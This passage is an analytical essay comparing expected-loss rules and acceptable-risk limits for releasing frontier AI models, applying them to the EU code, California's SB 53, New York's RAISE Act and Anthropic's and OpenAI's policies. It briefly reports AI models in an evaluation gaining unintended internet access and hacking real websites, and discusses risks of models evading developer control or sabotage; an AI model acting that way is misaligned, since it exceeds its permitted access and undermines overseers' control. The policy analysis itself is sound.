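Testing narrows the disagreement. If the model passes three rounds in a row, the top of the range falls to 0.02%, and even the strictest rule permits release. Two passes leave it at 0.1007%, just over the limit. But the developer may be equally unsure how good its tests are. If a round might detect only 40% of unsafe models instead of 80%, a cautious developer would need eight passes to meet the limit.

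The rules that depend on the top of the range also give a great deal of power to whoever sets it. One expert who insists on 20% can block a release under the worst-case rule, no matter how many others say 0.01%. A developer that picks its own experts can get a release allowed by choosing ones who give low estimates. Averaging reduces the influence of a single extreme estimate, but the developer then needs to defend its weights.

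### Harm with no clear upper bound

The expected loss has no upper bound if harms grow at least as fast as their probabilities shrink. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Martin Weitzman (2009) showed how a similar problem could undermine the economics of climate change. He listed "runaway computer systems" among the other catastrophes his result might apply to.

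Weitzman's argument starts with an analyst who has to estimate the spread of future outcomes from past observations. If the analyst knew the spread, and outcomes followed a bell curve, extreme disasters would be vanishingly unlikely. But the spread might be much larger than the data suggest, so the analyst has to average over the possible spreads. The resulting distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of a disaster falls relatively slowly as its size increases. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount removes it, because extreme events hardly ever appear in the data.

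In the model, an extra unit of consumption is worth more when people have less, and its value rises exponentially with the size of the disaster. The probability of the disaster falls only as a power of its size, so for large enough disasters the value grows faster than the probability falls. The amount that society should give up today for one guaranteed unit of future consumption is therefore infinite. Weitzman called this the dismal theorem.

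Weitzman kept the answer finite by assuming that consumption can't fall below a certain floor. The floor depends on how much consumption society would trade for a lower risk of its own destruction, a kind of value of life for civilisation as a whole. If that value is 1,000 times annual consumption, society should give up 83% of its consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. If it is 100 times, the same formula gives 33%. Weitzman thought nobody could be confident about the right figure. Jones's and Bostrom's models also stay finite by assumption, because they give extinction a fixed loss.

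A variation on the worked example shows how this affects testing. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the model is unsafe, and an unsafe model causes at least $1 trillion of harm. Each tenfold increase in harm is a tenth as likely, so the chance of $10 trillion or more is 0.01%, and this pattern continues without limit. The expected loss is then infinite, so to get a finite figure the developer counts any harm above some cap as equal to the cap.

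| Cap on harm | Expected loss | Expected-loss rule | Value of one round of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $1.0 billion | Release | $0 |
| $10 trillion | $3.3 billion | Release | $1.6 billion |
| $100 trillion | $5.6 billion | Release | $3.5 billion |
| $1,000 trillion | $7.9 billion | Release | $5.3 billion |
| $80,000 trillion | $12.3 billion | Withhold | $6.5 billion |
| None | Infinite | Withhold | $0 |

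The $80,000 trillion cap is roughly the value of everyone alive at $10 million each. Someone who also counts future generations would set it higher. The evidence about the model is the same in every row, but the choice of cap determines whether the developer may release the model and whether a $1 billion round of testing is worth running.

With no cap, an ordinary round of testing is worthless again. Even after the model passes, some chance of an infinite expected loss remains, so no result could justify release. Only a perfect test would be worth anything, just under $10 billion, because the most a developer can gain from testing is the benefit of releasing a safe model.

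### When the dismal theorem applies

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the dismal theorem needs very strong assumptions. His *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) uses building codes to show when tails matter. Planners might first consider only earthquakes likely to occur once a century, then once in a thousand years, then once in ten thousand. Usually the best distance between buildings and the fault soon stops changing as rarer earthquakes are included, but under the theorem it would keep changing indefinitely.

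One of Weitzman's assumptions is that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. On Weitzman's assumptions, society should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive.

The tail also has to be very fat. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the theorem holds only if the curvature of utility (Jones's γ) is greater than one plus a number that measures how quickly the tail thins out. Nordhaus estimated that number from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and most of the estimates were between about 2.3 and 4.5. If the number is 3, the theorem requires a curvature of at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

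This is reassuring about wars and depressions but less so about AI, because none of those disasters destroyed civilisation, and most of the affected countries had neighbours that could trade with them or send aid. At the lowest estimates, the theorem would also apply at a curvature of about 3.3, slightly above the 3 used in Jones's more cautious cases.

Nordhaus's third objection is that the theorem doesn't compare policies. If no policy can prevent the very worst outcomes, those outcomes are equally likely whatever society does, so they don't affect which policy is better. The same could be true of a decision to release an AI model if other developers are about to release equally dangerous ones.

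Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, accepts the objection about infinite losses but finds the other two less convincing. Policies often make the worst outcomes less likely without removing them, and Millner shows that the choice between such policies can still depend on the tail. A finite loss solves the mathematical problem but does not settle how society should value a catastrophe. Surveys may not settle this either, because Millner finds that under one standard way of combining preferences, society's possible loss can be infinite even if every individual's is finite. This happens because a tiny, extremely risk-averse minority can dominate the total.

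A developer can use Nordhaus's earthquake test whether or not the expected loss is infinite, by raising the cap and checking whether the decision changes. In the table, it changes at about $8,100 trillion, and a reviewer who sees that figure at least knows what the disagreement is about.

### What a limit leaves out

A regulator can apply an acceptable-risk limit without setting a cap on losses or a price on the collapse of civilisation. In the fat-tailed example, the chance of at least $1 trillion of harm is 0.1% in every row of the table, so the model always just meets the limit.

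An acceptable-risk limit still requires an estimate of the probability that harm reaches the cut-off, which is hard to make because it concerns the tail of the distribution. Whether the risk meets the limit also depends on where the regulator sets the cut-off. If the pattern above $1 trillion continued below it, the chance of at least $100 billion of harm would be 1%, ten times the 0.1% limit.

The limit also ignores how far the harm exceeds the cut-off. It treats two models alike if each has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, even when one could do far more damage. For example, a catastrophe from model A might always cause $1 trillion of harm, while one from model B has a 90% chance of causing $1 trillion and a 10% chance of causing $100 trillion.

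Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in a stated share of the worst cases, would distinguish them. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2000) made CVaR practical for investment decisions by showing how to find the portfolio that minimises it.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least $1 trillion of harm | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Average loss in the worst 0.1% of cases | $1 trillion | $10.9 trillion |
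| Average loss in the worst 1% of cases | $100 billion | $1.09 trillion |
| Expected loss | $1 billion | $10.9 billion |

In model A's worst 1% of cases, a catastrophe happens a tenth of the time, so the average loss in those cases is $100 billion. A regulator that capped this average at $200 billion would permit model A and forbid model B. A cap of this kind could also replace the original limit, because keeping the average loss in the worst 0.1% of cases at or below $1 trillion ensures that the chance of a loss above $1 trillion is at most 0.1%.

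However, CVaR brings back the difficulty that the limit avoided, because it depends on the analyst's cap on harm. In the fat-tailed example, the average loss in the worst 0.1% of cases is $5.6 trillion if harm is capped at $100 trillion, $12.3 trillion at the highest cap in the table, and infinite with no cap. CVaR is also hard to estimate from trials, because the worst 0.1% of 100,000 simulated deployments is only 100 cases, and one extreme case could dominate the average.

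A simpler solution is to set several limits on the probability of harm, such as 0.1% for $1 trillion, 0.01% for $10 trillion and 0.001% for $100 trillion. Koessler and colleagues report that risk thresholds with several pairs of likelihood and severity seem much more common than those with one. Model B would exceed the third limit, because its chance of causing $100 trillion of harm is 0.01%, ten times what is allowed. The regulator would not need to estimate average harm, but would have to judge even smaller probabilities.

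### Dangers nobody has listed

Both rules start from a list of things that could go wrong. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that this list is harder to write for AI than for most regulated technologies. When a new drug might damage the liver, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how to detect it, so the main question is how often it will happen. Many possible harms from frontier AI have never happened and no one has thought of them, and analysts can't assign a probability to an event they can't describe.

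Leaving dangers out of the estimate makes both calculations too optimistic. Suppose the known ways for the model to cause a catastrophe have a combined probability of 0.05%. The model appears to meet the limit, and the expected loss appears to be only $0.5 billion. If unlisted dangers add another 0.1%, the model exceeds the limit, but the expected-loss rule still permits release by a wide margin. A regulator could reserve half the limit for unlisted dangers, leaving 0.05% for known ones, but it would be guessing at the size of the reserve.

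Tests may not find the missing dangers either. In a 2024 RAND study, researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams might later have chosen a deadlier weapon or found other ways to use a model for mass harm.

Some dangers might not show up in the measure a regulator uses. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) include the possibility that people gradually and permanently lose any real influence over civilisation while remaining alive and prosperous. Under a limit defined in deaths or dollars, this would count as no harm. Sienicki and Sienicki examine step by step how such outcomes could happen, but decline to estimate their probability. They note that blocking one step makes that route less likely, but the other routes still need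 to be checked.

### Asking insurers to price imaginary disasters

American insurers already estimate losses from events that have never happened. Under a federal terrorism-insurance programme, the government sends them scenarios. In one recent scenario, a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta spreads radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres downwind. Insurers have to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers.

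In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the federal government run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. They wrote after Anthropic's Claude Mythos model had alarmed officials so much that the US Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair called in leading banks in April 2026. They believe nobody in government or business is ready for what is coming.

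*Dark Speculation* sets out the theory behind this idea. One group writes detailed scenarios, another estimates their probabilities and losses, and the process repeats. Carpenter and colleagues want the two groups to be independent. Each round moves some events from "unimagined" to "imagined but not yet observed". In their model, under reasonable assumptions, the process should give better estimates than past events alone. It could also calm exaggerated fears, because a vague threat may look much less likely once someone has to spell out every step.

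The exercise would help the expected-loss rule more directly than the limit. In the Atlanta scenario, insurers assume that the bomb goes off and estimate only what it would cost. A similar AI exercise would therefore improve estimates of harm and show which scenarios reach the cut-off for catastrophe, but the limit also needs a probability. *Dark Speculation* proposes that underwriters estimate the probability too, but they would have little experience to guide them. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), the public record of AI losses runs from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to a 2025 lawsuit over false statements that cost a solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. A $1 trillion catastrophe would be more than 10,000 times larger than the solar company's loss.

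Insurers' estimates may be least useful for the worst cases. Insurance normally works by spreading risk over many policies, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* explains that if the tail is heavy enough, each new policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premiums to pay for it. Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that Anthropic has warned prospective investors of a related problem, which is that no single insurer may have the capacity to cover such an event. An insurer also has little commercial reason to estimate losses beyond what it would have to pay, so an official exercise would need to include the total harm to society, even harm that no policy covers.

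### Who has to prove what

When the evidence can't settle whether a model is safe enough, whether it can be released depends on who has the burden of proof. The developer can't release the model while there is serious doubt if it has to show that the risk is acceptable, but it can if the regulator has to show that the risk is unacceptable.

With a range of 0.01% to 2%, the developer would have to bring the top of the range below the required level, whereas the regulator would have to bring the bottom above it. The next table shows the consecutive test results each would need.

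| Burden of proof | 0.1% limit | 1% break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| On the developer | Three passes to release | One pass to release |
| On the regulator | Two flags to block | Three flags to block |

Shifting the burden of proof changes the decision under either rule. It also changes who wants to test, because a developer that may release its model by default can have the same reason to avoid tests as a developer whose estimated risk is just below a limit.

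The precautionary principle is the best-known argument for putting the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. In its strong form, it forbids an activity until someone shows it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precautions create risks of their own, so the strong form would forbid the precautions too. For example, withholding an AI model might delay a medical treatment or help a less careful rival.

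Sunstein nonetheless defended a narrower version for catastrophes, the catastrophic harm precautionary principle. It supports special precautions against the worst cases, partly because people tend to neglect very large, unlikely losses and politicians put off paying for distant benefits. When nobody can assign probabilities, it may justify acting to eliminate the worst case. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that in such cases Sunstein doesn't require a precaution's benefits to exceed its costs, only that regulators choose the least costly means of achieving their goal. The 1992 Rio Declaration similarly says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against irreversible damage.

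In the worked example, the goal might be to bring the top of the range below 0.1%. Three rounds of testing would do this for $3 billion if the model passed them all. If the model passed one round, adding a $1 billion safeguard that prevents 90% of catastrophes would bring the risk to about 0.05%, for a total of $2 billion. A regulator can recommend the second plan without putting a dollar value on a catastrophe.

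Commentators disagree about whether AI calls for this much caution. An article in Lawfare calls AI a prime example of a technology that needs a maximin approach, because its future is uncertain and most experts see a substantial risk of catastrophe. The article calls California's SB 1047 a small step in the right direction. The bill, which the governor later vetoed, would have required basic safety measures. The law professor John McGinnis, quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, sees an overwhelming case against current regulation for existential risk, because such regulation would hold back AI's extraordinary benefits.

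Sunstein has also become more explicit about the dangers of maximin. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, he argues, against a standard view in economics, that people sometimes cannot assign probabilities, and he suggests that AI may be such a case. He warns that eliminating the worst case, though tempting, has serious problems. Weitzman, who called his own theorem a "generalized precautionary principle", similarly worried that taking it too literally might freeze all progress.

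A burden of proof stops progress if nobody can meet it. No amount of testing could show that the combined probability of all unlisted dangers is below 0.1%, so a regulator that demanded this would be banning new models without saying so. To avoid this, the regulator has to state what evidence would be enough, for example three independent passes and a search for new dangers by an outside team with a fixed amount of time. Some risk from unlisted dangers would remain, and the regulator would be accepting it on the public's behalf.

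## Which rule do AI laws and company policies follow?

No major AI law or company policy follows either rule exactly. The ones described here don't set a maximum probability of catastrophe or require developers to calculate an expected loss. Most use a verbal standard, such as whether a risk is "acceptable", and let the developer judge whether its model meets that standard. Some are closer to one rule than the other, and Anthropic changed which rule its policy was closer to in February 2026.

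The main public rules are the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives companies a way to comply with the AI Act, and two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic and OpenAI have their own policies, and Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill in Congress.

| Instrument | Closest rule | Number | What ends the evaluation | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
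| EU code | Limit, which the developer sets | None | A justification that each risk is acceptable, with a safety margin | Developer, subject to the European Commission |
| SB 53 | Neither | Size of harm only | Whatever the developer's published framework specifies | Developer |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Neither | Size of harm only | Whatever the developer's published framework specifies | Developer |
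| Anthropic, to version 2.2 | Limit, through capability thresholds | None for probability | A case that the model is well below a threshold, or that stronger safeguards work | Anthropic's executives |
| Anthropic, version 3 | Expected loss, in words | None for probability | A judgement that benefits justify the risks | Anthropic's executives, sometimes with its board |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Probably a limit | None reported | A review of the safety case | OpenAI |
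| Draft federal bill | Limit, with the burden of proof on the government | None reported | No fixed point reported | Developer, unless a court blocks release |

### The European code

The EU published its code in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

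The code's safety and security chapter allows a signatory to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. This rule takes the form of a limit. Every signatory has to consider four risks: loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, the signatory defines measurable tiers of model capability, to which it can add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The signatory then explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and why that method is good enough.

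The developer also has to include a safety margin, because the model may become more capable after the tests, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and the safeguards may fail. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. In the worked example, a developer whose risk estimate might be too low by a factor of three would need an estimate of about 0.03% or lower to be sure of meeting a 0.1% limit.

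The provisions on acceptance do not mention a model's benefits, so a developer can't use those benefits to excuse a risk above its own criteria. But the developer writes the criteria and could make them more lenient because it expects large benefits.

Evaluation ends when the developer can justify its decision in a report to the EU's AI Office. The report must describe the safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Outside evaluators normally have to test the model too, unless the developer cannot find qualified ones. A developer can do less if the new model is at least as safe as one that has been through the full process. To show this, the developer needs benchmark scores no higher than the earlier model's and no reason to expect new routes to harm.

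The developer makes the first decision, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies and make them restrict or withdraw a model. If the Commission starts rejecting developers' criteria as too lenient, it could in practice set the limit under the code.

### California and New York

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

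These figures supply only part of an acceptable-risk limit. In the formula P(L ≥ C) ≤ δ, they set the size of harm, C, but not the acceptable probability, δ. The word "material" excludes trivial risks, but the law doesn't specify whether a 0.01% chance of 51 deaths is material, or whether a 1% chance is.

SB 53 also doesn't forbid the release of a model that poses a catastrophic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds, assess risks and apply safeguards. They must also publish summaries of their assessments when they release a new frontier model. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer could release the worked example's model at a 0.5% risk if its framework allowed this and it reported the risk honestly.

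Documents also use "catastrophic" for harms of very different sizes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses it for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and the company deals with SB 53's definition in separate documents. A probability limit that suits one definition may not suit the other, because smaller catastrophes are usually more likely.

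New York came closer to setting a limit. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature's leaders had agreed to amend it. The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the prohibition and follows California's approach of published frameworks and incident reports.

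Even the original test might have worked more like the expected-loss rule. American courts often decide whether a risk was unreasonable by comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size, a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. If the precaution is withholding the model, the burden is the lost benefit, so a court would compare the benefit, B, with the expected loss, E[L]. The developer in the worked example could have argued that a 0.5% risk was reasonable because the expected loss was half the benefit.

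### Anthropic's limit, up to version 2.2

The state laws leave so much to company frameworks partly because the frameworks came first. Anthropic published the earliest in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. Williams and Freund describe these frameworks as a foundation for the European, Californian and New York rules.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the change, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep "risks below acceptable levels". The policy used capability thresholds, each with required safeguards meant to make the risk acceptable, but never gave the acceptable level as a number. Anthropic had weighed benefits when it designed these standards, but a more useful model still had to meet the same ones.

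Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested fully. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines training compute with improvements in algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and better prompting. If the model met neither condition, it needed no further testing.

Otherwise, Anthropic had to make a case that the model was unlikely to reach any dangerous threshold. It had to identify the main routes to harm and show through tests that the model lacked the necessary skills. The testers had to use a version without safety training and assume an attacker with realistic resources. They also had to forecast how much the results might improve before the next full assessment. Ideally, all of this would take about a month.

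The burden of proof was on Anthropic. If it could not show that a model was below the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. The company then had to either show that stronger safeguards worked or restrict the model. In the worst case, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the final decision and had to inform the board before deployment.

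The process gradually became harder to apply. The first version required a sixfold buffer between the models Anthropic tested and the point of danger. In October 2024 the company removed this figure because the science of evaluation was too immature for it to predict how large the buffer should be.

By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it difficult to judge even whether a model had crossed a threshold in its policy. One threshold was the ability to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who worked remotely. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It replaced the policy two weeks later.

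### Version 3: weighing risks against benefits

Anthropic now says one aim of its policy is to ensure that, for the world as a whole, the benefits of its models exceed their costs. This is the expected-loss rule in words. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models, in which it must explain whether and why it believes the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision.

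Anthropic kept an acceptable-risk limit only as a recommendation for the whole industry. Version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026, describes both the company's own plans and what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its current filters, access controls and security | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
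| Replace the rare experts needed to design new types | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security against very capable attackers |
| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Security research, comprehensive logs of AI development, alignment tests and outside review of its reports | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, malicious employees and the models themselves |

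The recommendations act as a limit because no benefit can make up for a weak argument. But they don't give a number either, and "significantly more likely" could mean very different things to different developers. Anthropic acknowledges this problem and would prefer to solve it by having third parties decide which developers' arguments are adequate.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) also commits the company to delaying development and deployment in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It must then delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. It must then delay until its overall protection at least matches theirs.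 Something like the old limit therefore applies again when keeping it would not put Anthropic behind its competitors. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

### How Anthropic made the judgement in 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the new policy. It rated the danger from sabotage by AI models and from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the danger from automated research as "very low". The rating for new types of chemical and biological weapons was "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic concluded that its work to date passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because that work kept the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things.

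METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to some non-public material when it reviewed the section on automated research. It found significant problems with the rigour of the analysis and did not think the report adequately supported the "very low" rating. Under the policy, outside reviewers publish their criticism and Anthropic's executives decide what to do about it, so such a finding has no direct effect on release.

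Anthropic later described the misalignment risk from Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August it raised its overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

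The August report also gave a formula for this risk, which Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic defined the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. For each kind of misalignment,

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards miss.

This is an expected loss, but Anthropic filled in the terms mainly with phrases such as "very unlikely", which could describe a 1% or a 0.01% chance of misalignment. If the harm is $1 trillion and safeguards miss a tenth of it, the expected loss is $1 billion at 1% and $10 million at 0.01%. Mowshowitz accepts the formula but doesn't know how anyone would calculate the total. Anthropic's arguments pointed to a "very low" risk, but it chose "low" because it was uncertain about those arguments.

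Anthropic estimated a 1–10% chance that a given threat actor would try to develop a new biological weapon, a 1–10% chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone would then release the weapon, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying these gives a risk between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. With ten actors, the range would be 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the overall range Mowshowitz reports.

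The top of that range is about 0.2% a year. Anthropic also noted that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and it expected a new weapon to do at least ten times as much harm. On these figures, the top of the range implies about twice the expected damage in the COVID-19 example.

Mowshowitz thought several of the probabilities were too low, especially for accidental release, and pointed out that the chance of success depends on how much AI helps. Unless Anthropic estimates how much its models raise each probability, the figures describe the overall threat and not the harm that releasing a model adds, which is a serious gap for either rule.

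Anthropic's case for the benefits was a list of its activities, including delaying the wider release of Mythos Preview, refusing to let customers use its models for some kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons, supporting safety laws, and publishing information about risk. The company again concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test. Mowshowitz saw some merit in the list but observed that Anthropic could not be objective about it.

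The list is also a weak argument for releasing any particular model, because most of the benefits come from having Anthropic at the frontier, and Anthropic could still provide many of them if it withheld that model. An expected-loss rule for releases has to count the benefit that each release adds. Otherwise, the same list could justify releasing almost any model.

The report openly described failures. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters were off for eleven months. Mowshowitz also describes an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found this only in a later review. These failures directly affect the last term of the formula, the share of harm that safeguards miss, because a safeguard that is switched off misses all the harm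 it was meant to prevent.

Anthropic said it had no plans to release Model 2, its most capable internal model. Mowshowitz suggests several possible reasons, including that Anthropic may have built the model specifically for internal work, so the statement is not evidence that the cost-benefit test blocked a release.

### The collective-action defence

Anthropic defends version 3 mainly by arguing that the danger depends on what all frontier developers do. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the more responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

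The argument can be right in a particular case. Suppose Anthropic can release a model with a 0.5% risk of catastrophe. If it does not, its customers will move to a rival, and their use of the rival's model will add a 1% risk. Withholding the model would satisfy a limit on Anthropic's own releases but double the risk to society.

However, every developer can make the same argument. If five developers each release a model with an independent 0.5% risk because the others would do so anyway, the total risk is about 2.5%. All five might prefer a world in which nobody released one. Anthropic draws a similar conclusion and therefore wants rules for the whole industry. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS, quotes the company as finding it "alarming" that the world seemed on track to develop superhuman systems without stronger safety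 mechanisms across the industry.

Williams and Freund agree that the collective-action problem is real but criticise Anthropic's response. They argue that a pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and might have pushed governments to act. They do not expect the same effect from a report that finds an unacceptable risk and still justifies deployment. Many companies also modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and may now weaken their commitments without adding the same transparency.

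They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys the most capable models. If only regulation can solve the problem, they say, Anthropic should push harder for it. Their overall view became more positive as they studied the policy, partly because Anthropic had not weakened its existing safeguards and no other frontier company explained its decisions in such a structured way.

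These criticisms are reasonable, and the suggestion about staffing is especially hard to rebut. Competition may explain why a company cannot promise to stop, but it is a weaker reason not to promise a minimum level of safety work.

### Arguments from marginal risk

The collective-action defence is closely related to the marginal-risk argument, in which a developer argues that much of the danger would exist without its model. Anthropic's policy had already allowed for this argument before version 3. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.2 had a broader escape clause that covered any competitor whose weaker safeguards posed a serious risk to the world, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little risk.

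Williams and Freund explain that before Version 3, Anthropic began with strict safeguards for future models and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Under Version 3, it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic has also added some checks on marginal-risk arguments. If it considers the risk across the industry high and relies partly on such an argument, its report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also analyse the benefits of continuing and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees parts of the policy, must approve the report.

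OpenAI similarly said in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

A consistent marginal analysis has to treat benefits the same way as risks. Suppose a rival's model already provides 90% of the benefit in the worked example and creates 90% of the risk. Releasing the new model then adds a benefit of $1 billion and an expected loss of $0.5 billion. The ratio of benefit to expected loss is the same as before, so the expected-loss rule gives the same answer. If the developer subtracts the rival's share from the risk but not from the benefit, it will compare $10 billion with $0.5 billion and overstate the ratio tenfold.

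The marginal argument can reverse the decision under a limit. The added risk is then 0.05% instead of 0.5%, so it falls below the 0.1% limit and the developer may release a model it otherwise could not. The choice of baseline therefore matters more under a limit.

SB 53 uses a stricter baseline for dangerous information. A developer can disregard information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model such as those behind chatbots). A rival's careless release therefore does not excuse a developer whose model provides the same information. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy also used a baseline that does not rise as AI models improve, comparing a model's help with weapons to the online resources available in 2023.

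### OpenAI's safety cases and the draft federal bill

OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk*, in November 2026, that it had introduced safety cases. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before public release. Deciding on internal use separately is useful because a model can cause harm before the public has access to it.

A company can use a safety case to follow either rule, because it chooses what the case must prove. The case could argue that the probability of catastrophe is below 0.1%, or that expected benefits exceed expected harm. OpenAI's 2025 framework was closer to a limit. Before releasing a model with a "High" capability, the company had to have safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, which it defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic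 damage. Like SB 53, the framework specified a size of harm but no acceptable probability. OpenAI's leadership made the decision, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight from a board committee.

A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Politico published the confidential text in October 2026. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would rewrite it.

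The word "imminent" could make the standard very hard to meet. In the worked example, two flags in a row would raise the probability that the model is unsafe from 0.5% to 24%. The expected loss would be about $243 billion and the benefit $10 billion, so the expected-loss rule would forbid release. The 0.1% limit would also forbid it. A judge could still decide that the catastrophe was not imminent, because it would probably never happen or might be years away.

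The draft also reverses the burden of proof in Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry, which would require developers to make a strong argument for safety and third parties to decide whether it was adequate. Under the draft, the government would have to prove the danger, often with evidence that only the developer has. Requiring a court's approval protects companies from officials who might block a model for political reasons. But a law could provide much of that protection and keep the burden on developers by letting them appeal to a court if a regulator rejects their safety case.
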